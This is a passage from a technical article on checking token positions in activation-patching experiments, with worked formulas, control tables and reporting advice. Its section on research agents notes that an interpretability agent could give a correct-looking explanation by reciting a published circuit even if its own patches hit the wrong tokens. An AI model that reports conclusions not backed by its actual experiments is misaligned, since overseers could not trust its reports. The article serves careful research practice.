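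**Decoding the selected tokens** and comparing the result with the intended text would have exposed the Llama 3 offset fault, because the tokens selected for "brown" decode to "fox". The code should decode the whole span before it picks the last token, because the last token alone may not identify the text. The last token of "The Space Needle" is "le", which occurs in many other words, and a token that holds only part of a character decodes to a placeholder.

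An assertion that a token decodes to the expected word can pass even when the code has found the wrong occurrence of that word. If a prompt mentions Mary twice, both mentions decode to "Mary", and TransformerLens' function for finding a token returns the first match unless the researcher asks for the last. When a word can occur more than once, the code should also check the neighboring words.

**Counting the BOS tokens** is best done before padding. If a tokenizer has no padding token, TransformerLens instead uses the end-of-text token, which in GPT-2 is also the BOS token. A prompt with three padding tokens on the left would then appear to start with four BOS tokens.

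**Comparing the two prompts** about John and Mary should give exactly [10] as the list of differing positions. A longer list could mean that a name has split or that the template inserted a different date. The comparison doesn't show whether tokens with the same index have the same role, so two prompts that mention the names in opposite orders would pass.

When every prompt follows a fixed pattern, the code can also calculate the correct length. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studies how models learn a rule such as "the third item repeats the first" from examples made of arbitrary words. Each example takes up six tokens: three words, two separators and a line break. The final, incomplete example takes up four. With $n$ complete examples, and $b$ equal to 1 if there is a BOS token and 0 if not, the positions are

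$$\text{third word of example } i = b + 6i + 4, \qquad \text{final token} = b + 6n + 3, \qquad \text{length} = b + 6n + 4.$$

With a BOS token and one complete example, the third word is at position 5, the final token is at position 10, and the length is 11. Wessel checks that every prompt has the calculated length. The check catches a split word or a second BOS token, but not two errors that cancel out, such as a missing BOS token and a word split in two.

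**Recorded version numbers** help explain why saved and new token IDs differ, although they don't detect the error. The tokenizer's files need a recorded version as well as the library, because their developers can change them without a new library release.

### Patching a run into itself

If the source and target are the same prompt, the saved activation equals the one it replaces ($a' = a$), so the patch must not change the output. If the output does change, the code that saves or inserts activations has a bug.

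Patching a run into itself would probably have exposed the StableLM-2 error, because inserting nearly final activations at every layer should change the output even when both runs use the same prompt. The corrected code in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* saves and inserts activations through the same mechanism, which ensures that the layers match. The paper also describes a conflict between its patching code and the Transformers library that could return "not a number" without raising an error, which the same test would reveal.

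However, this test misses token index errors if both runs use the same index, because copying a vector over itself changes nothing, whether it belongs to the name or the comma. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes a model's internal features, includes a similar test, in which comparing a graph of co-active features with itself gives a similarity of exactly 1. The paper notes that this does not test the tokenizer.

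### Rebuilding the source run from its embeddings

A stronger test patches the embeddings, before the first layer. If two prompts have the same length in tokens and the code patches every position where their tokens differ, the patched run must give the same output as the source run.

To see why, let $t_i$ and $t'_i$ be the target's and source's tokens at position $i$. Let $E$ be the embedding table and $p_i$ the position encoding, if the model adds one at the input. If the code patches the set of positions $S$, the model's input becomes

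$$\tilde{x}_i = \begin{cases} E[t'_i] + p_i & \text{if } i \in S, \\ E[t_i] + p_i & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

The source run's input is $E[t'_i] + p_i$ at every position. The patched run's input matches it at the patched positions $S$, where the code copied the vector, and at any other position where $t_i = t'_i$. So if $S$ contains all of $D$, the set of positions where the tokens differ, the whole input matches and the remaining layers perform the same computation on the same numbers.

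If the patch misses $D$ entirely, it replaces vectors with identical ones and leaves the target run unchanged. If it covers only part of $D$, the model processes a mixture of the two prompts. For the prompts about John and Mary, with their unpatched scores of 4.276 (source) and −2.738 (target), the test must give these results:

| Positions patched at the input | Score | Matches the source run? |
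|---|---|---|
| 10, the repeated name | 4.276 | yes |
| 9, the comma | −2.738 | no |
| 4, the first "Mary" | −2.738 | no |
| 9 and 10 | 4.276 | yes |

The last row shows that the test can miss an extra position. If both prompts have the same token there, patching it makes no difference at the input but can matter in later layers. The researcher should also check that the patched positions are exactly $D$. Patching every position always passes the test for the same reason. Rios-Sialer and colleagues patch the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice, because patching it at all positions is uninformative.

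The test has to select positions with the same code as the real experiment. If it instead finds $D$ by comparing token IDs, it will pass even when the experiment patches a different word.

Rounding may make the outputs differ slightly, so it helps to run the test at high precision. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), for example, uses 32-bit numbers for its work on activations and, where possible, 16-bit numbers for behavioural tests. Some models, apparently including Gemma 4 E4B, also feed information about each token into later layers, and for these the test has to patch that information too.

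When the prompts differ in length, a more limited test is to copy the last layer's vector from the source prompt's final token to the target prompt's final token. This must reproduce the source's prediction, but it tests only the index of the final token.

A guaranteed result like this can help check an index, but it is not evidence about how the model works. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) places trained vectors in front of logic questions to change a model's answers, then patches between runs with and without them. The paper leaves the last layer out of its results because patching the answer token there is nearly the same as reading the other run's output. The added vectors shift the question's tokens to the right, so the code matches tokens by content and never patches the added positions.

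### Neighbouring positions and full sweeps

Repeating the experiment one position to each side of the chosen token shows how much an off-by-one index error would change the result. For the drug names in the first section, such an error in either direction would have at least halved the effect. Reporting the effects at all three positions gives readers some evidence that the index is correct.

A larger effect at a neighbouring position is a reason to check the index, but it doesn't prove there is an error. Attention may already have moved the information there, or a split word may need more layers before its last piece represents the whole word. Switching to the position with the largest effect would bias the result upwards, unless the researcher chooses the position on one set of examples and measures the effect on another.

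A sweep over all positions allows a stricter test. The source and target runs are identical before the first token that differs, so patching any earlier position must have zero effect in every layer, apart from rounding. The researcher can check this without patching by subtracting one run's activations from the other's.

Suppose the labels on a chart come from a list of tokens that omits the BOS token, while the activations include it. In the John and Mary example, the differences then appear to begin at "gave", although the prompts first differ at the name before it. A researcher can tell from this that the labels are off by one, even without knowing how large the effects should be.

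*Spontaneous Context Restoration* patches the corrupted positions of a prompt separately from the unchanged ones, which provides a similar check. At the input, patching only the unchanged positions must have no effect. If there is an effect, the code has put at least one position in the wrong group.

In some experiments, researchers can predict which position will matter. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a model that makes predictions from tables. With one test sample, the paper patched each of the 265 positions in turn, and only the last, which holds the label to predict, restored the full output. With 64 test samples and 328 positions, the label was again in the last position, but every effect was small and the largest was three positions earlier. The paper explains that the measurement now averages over the samples, so no single position has much influence. A patching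 sweep can therefore be correct even without a clear peak.

A sweep can also miss tokens that matter only in combination. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit that needs both "Nobel" and "Peace" to predict "Prize". Restoring just one of the words has no effect when both are wrong in the target run, but corrupting either one when both are right breaks the prediction. A name split into two tokens could behave the same way, which is a good reason to run the sweep in both directions.

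### Controls with other donors, heads and tokens

Patching studies often include controls to show that an effect is specific. Some of these controls rule out other explanations but don't catch index errors.

Wessel took activations from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with only one, then measured how often the model followed the rule. The prompt that supplies the activations is the donor. Most of the patches replace the outputs of selected attention heads at the final token. There are two controls:

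- **Shuffled-token donor:** the donor prompt follows the same rule but contains none of the same words.
- **Random heads:** the patch replaces the same number of heads, chosen at random from outside the circuit.

Both controls patch the same positions as the main experiment. The table gives accuracy on the rule that the third word repeats the first. "Induction heads" are those Wessel describes as applying the rule. The full circuit also includes heads at the examples' third words.

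| Patch | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 59.5% |
| Induction heads, matching donor | 70.5% | 83.0% |
| Induction heads, shuffled-token donor | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Full circuit, matching donor | 87.5% | 94.5% |
| Random heads | 9.0% | 66.5% |

Replacing random heads does not produce the improvement. The shuffled-token donor shows how much of the effect carries over to different words. In Llama, all of it does, which suggests that these heads carry the rule and not the words themselves.

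Neither control rules out an index error. If the formula for the final token's index omitted Gemma's BOS token, the code would patch the last word instead of the separator after it, and both controls would patch that word too. The effects might then all be small, and the researcher could conclude that the model has no such circuit. The length check is better at catching this error.

Comparing models can also help show whether a position formula is wrong. Patching only the heads at the examples' third words raised accuracy by just 3 points in Gemma, but by 22.5 points in Llama, which has a BOS token like Gemma, and by 30 points in Qwen3 4B, which has none. The formula for those positions was the same in all three models, so an error in it is unlikely to explain Gemma's small effect.

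Patching random tokens instead of random heads tests the position, though only roughly. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave two models descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Some prompts included the user's opinion that the writer was in the wrong. The researchers kept the model's response fixed and patched activations between runs with and without the opinion. Patching the question and "filler" tokens, such as line breaks, closed 16.2% of the gap between the runs' predictions in Gemma 4 E4B and 19.3% in a DeepSeek model. Across the sets of tokens they tested, patching had about 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of patching the same number of random tokens.

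So the chosen tokens matter more than most, but the control would not catch every index error. The question is a few dozen tokens long, so a span shifted by one position would still contain nearly all of them. The same shift would miss most of the filler tokens, because many of them stand alone between words.

Each check leaves some faults undetected, so a researcher needs several of them:

| Check | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
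|---|---|---|
| Compare saved and new token IDs | tokenizer update, retokenization | wrong index in the right sequence |
| Decode the selected tokens | neighbouring word, padding, incomplete span | wrong occurrence of the same word |
| Count BOS tokens | missing or duplicated BOS token | other text added by the template |
| Compare the prompts' tokens | unequal length, unintended difference | same index but different roles |
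| Patch a run into itself | wrong layer, faulty patching code | wrong index used in both runs |
| Patch the input embeddings | patch that misses a differing token | extra positions, tokens that are the same in both prompts |
| Repeat at neighbouring positions | index one position from a clear peak | errors where several positions have similar effects |
| Sweep all positions | shifted labels, effects before the first difference | wrong choice of position after the first difference |
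| Shuffled-token donor | effect that depends on particular words | wrong index, which the control shares |
| Random heads | effect of replacing any heads | wrong index, which the control shares |
| Random tokens | positions no better than chance | small shift of a long span |

### Counting the examples that fail

Many researchers leave out examples that fail a check. This is reasonable, but the failures are rarely random. Rare words and words in less common languages are the most likely to be excluded. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, for instance, the answers that split into multiple tokens came from the medical and financial questions, and none came from the third subject, transport.

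An overall count can hide this. Suppose a researcher builds 500 pairs of words in English and 500 in Finnish, and keeps a pair only if both words are single tokens. At mBERT's rates of 14% split words in English and 67% in Finnish, and if the two words in a pair split independently, the share of pairs that remain is $0.86^2$, or 74%, for English and $0.33^2$, or 11%, for Finnish:

| Language | Pairs built | Pairs kept | True effect |
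|---|---|---|---|
| English | 500 | 370 | 0.60 |
| Finnish | 500 | 54 | 0.30 |
| Both | 1,000 | 424 | 0.45 |

The effects are invented for illustration. The average over the remaining pairs is 0.56, close to the English value, because 87% of them are English. Readers couldn't tell this from a paper that reported only "we kept 424 of 1,000 pairs". Separate counts for each language also show that the Finnish result comes from only 54 pairs, probably of unusually common words.

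Filters based on the model's answers need the same treatment. When looking for important heads, Wessel used only prompts that the model answered correctly, and noted where few remained. In an additional test on letter sequences, one condition had no usable pairs when the prompt contained one example and only four when it contained two.

### Research agents that patch by number

Language models now run some interpretability experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that works out what each component of a known circuit does. The agent proposes hypotheses, writes new prompts, and calls tools for patching and for reading attention patterns. It made 6,382 tool calls in the study, far more than a person would want to check by hand.

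The patching tool takes two lists of prompts and two lists of integer token positions. Another tool lists a prompt's tokens with their indices, and its instructions include a warning that correct positions are critical. But the agent has to copy the right number from one tool to the other, and positions that are correct for the original prompts may be wrong for prompts the agent writes itself.

The instructions given to the agent contain such a mistake. Their patching example labels position 10 as "Italy" in the prompt "The capital city of France is Paris. The capital city of Italy is". Counting from 0 with one token per word or full stop, "Italy" is at position 12, or 13 with a BOS token. Position 10 is "city", or "capital" with a BOS token. The example's other prompt has the same structure, so its label for "Germany" is wrong too.

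An agent that ran this example might measure a nonzero effect and attribute it to "Italy". But the prompts also differ in their first sentences, about France and Austria, and the vector at position 10 can contain information from those sentences. In another example, a call for attention patterns provides five prompts but only four positions. If the code pairs the two lists with Python's `zip` function, it will skip the fifth prompt without raising an error.

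These are demonstrated errors in the instructions, but there is no evidence that they caused a false finding. The instructions also omit a wrong index as a possible explanation for a patch that has no effect. They list only two: the component doesn't influence the answer, or both runs contain the same relevant information.

Haklay and colleagues evaluated the agent by comparing its explanations with published ones for six tasks, using GPT-5 as the judge. They found several problems with this approach, and three of their results suggest that it would often miss index errors:

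- Claude could recite the published circuit for the task about John and Mary, including the individual heads. An agent could therefore give the right explanation even if its own patches had hit the wrong tokens.
- A simpler system that could not design experiments scored about as well as the agent. The score therefore reveals little about the quality of the agent's experiments.
- The researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly rearranged ones. The scores fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was noise.

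They also propose an evaluation that needs no published explanation. If the agent says that two attention heads do the same job, swapping the heads' weights should barely change the model's output. This tests the agent's conclusions against the model, but doesn't check the token positions it used to reach them.

Running the code reveals more than reading the report. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks interpretability research by examining and running its code. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by research agents and 10 by people. The agent found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers identified, plus 51 that they missed. It agreed with the reviewers more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% on average when it could not run the code or could read only the report.

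Many of the failures were arrays of the wrong shape. These stopped the program, so research agents often noticed and fixed them. A wrong token position that is still within range doesn't stop the program, and rerunning the same code repeats the error. An independent replication is more likely to expose it, provided it finds the positions again from the text. In one project, Bai and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.72 where the original report gave 0.66, and traced the difference to the original's use of only some of the examples.

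A safer patching tool would accept a word and its occurrence, such as "Italy, first mention", and find the position itself. It would return the result along with the token it had patched in each run, so the agent, and anyone reading its logs later, could see immediately that it had patched "city".

### What a paper should report

To find the same token, another researcher needs more than an index. A paper or its published code should include:

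- the exact versions of the model, tokenizer and libraries, and the numerical precision
- one complete rendered prompt with its token IDs, and the IDs of all prompts in the published data
- whether the input had a BOS token, default system text and a generation prompt, and which side the padding was on
- each position as a rule, an index and a token, such as "last token of the subject, position 10, 'Mary'"
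- the rule for words that the tokenizer splits and for spans that start or end inside a token
- the positions in both runs, if the prompts have different lengths
- the number of examples dropped at each step, by language or other relevant group
- the results at neighbouring positions, or a sweep over all of them

Several studies already do part of this. Wessel gives the formulas for all patched positions and lists which models have a BOS token. Im and colleagues state the first and last words of the question they patch, and include every token that overlaps it. They also define filler tokens separately for each model, including the spaces around bullet points. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* reports turning off the automatic BOS token for models without a valid one, such as Qwen, and links each published data file to the table or figure it supports.

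Running a model on an Apple graphics processor may produce incorrect results without an error, according to a comment in TransformerLens' code. If two researchers have identical token IDs and positions but different activations, it is worth comparing their hardware too.
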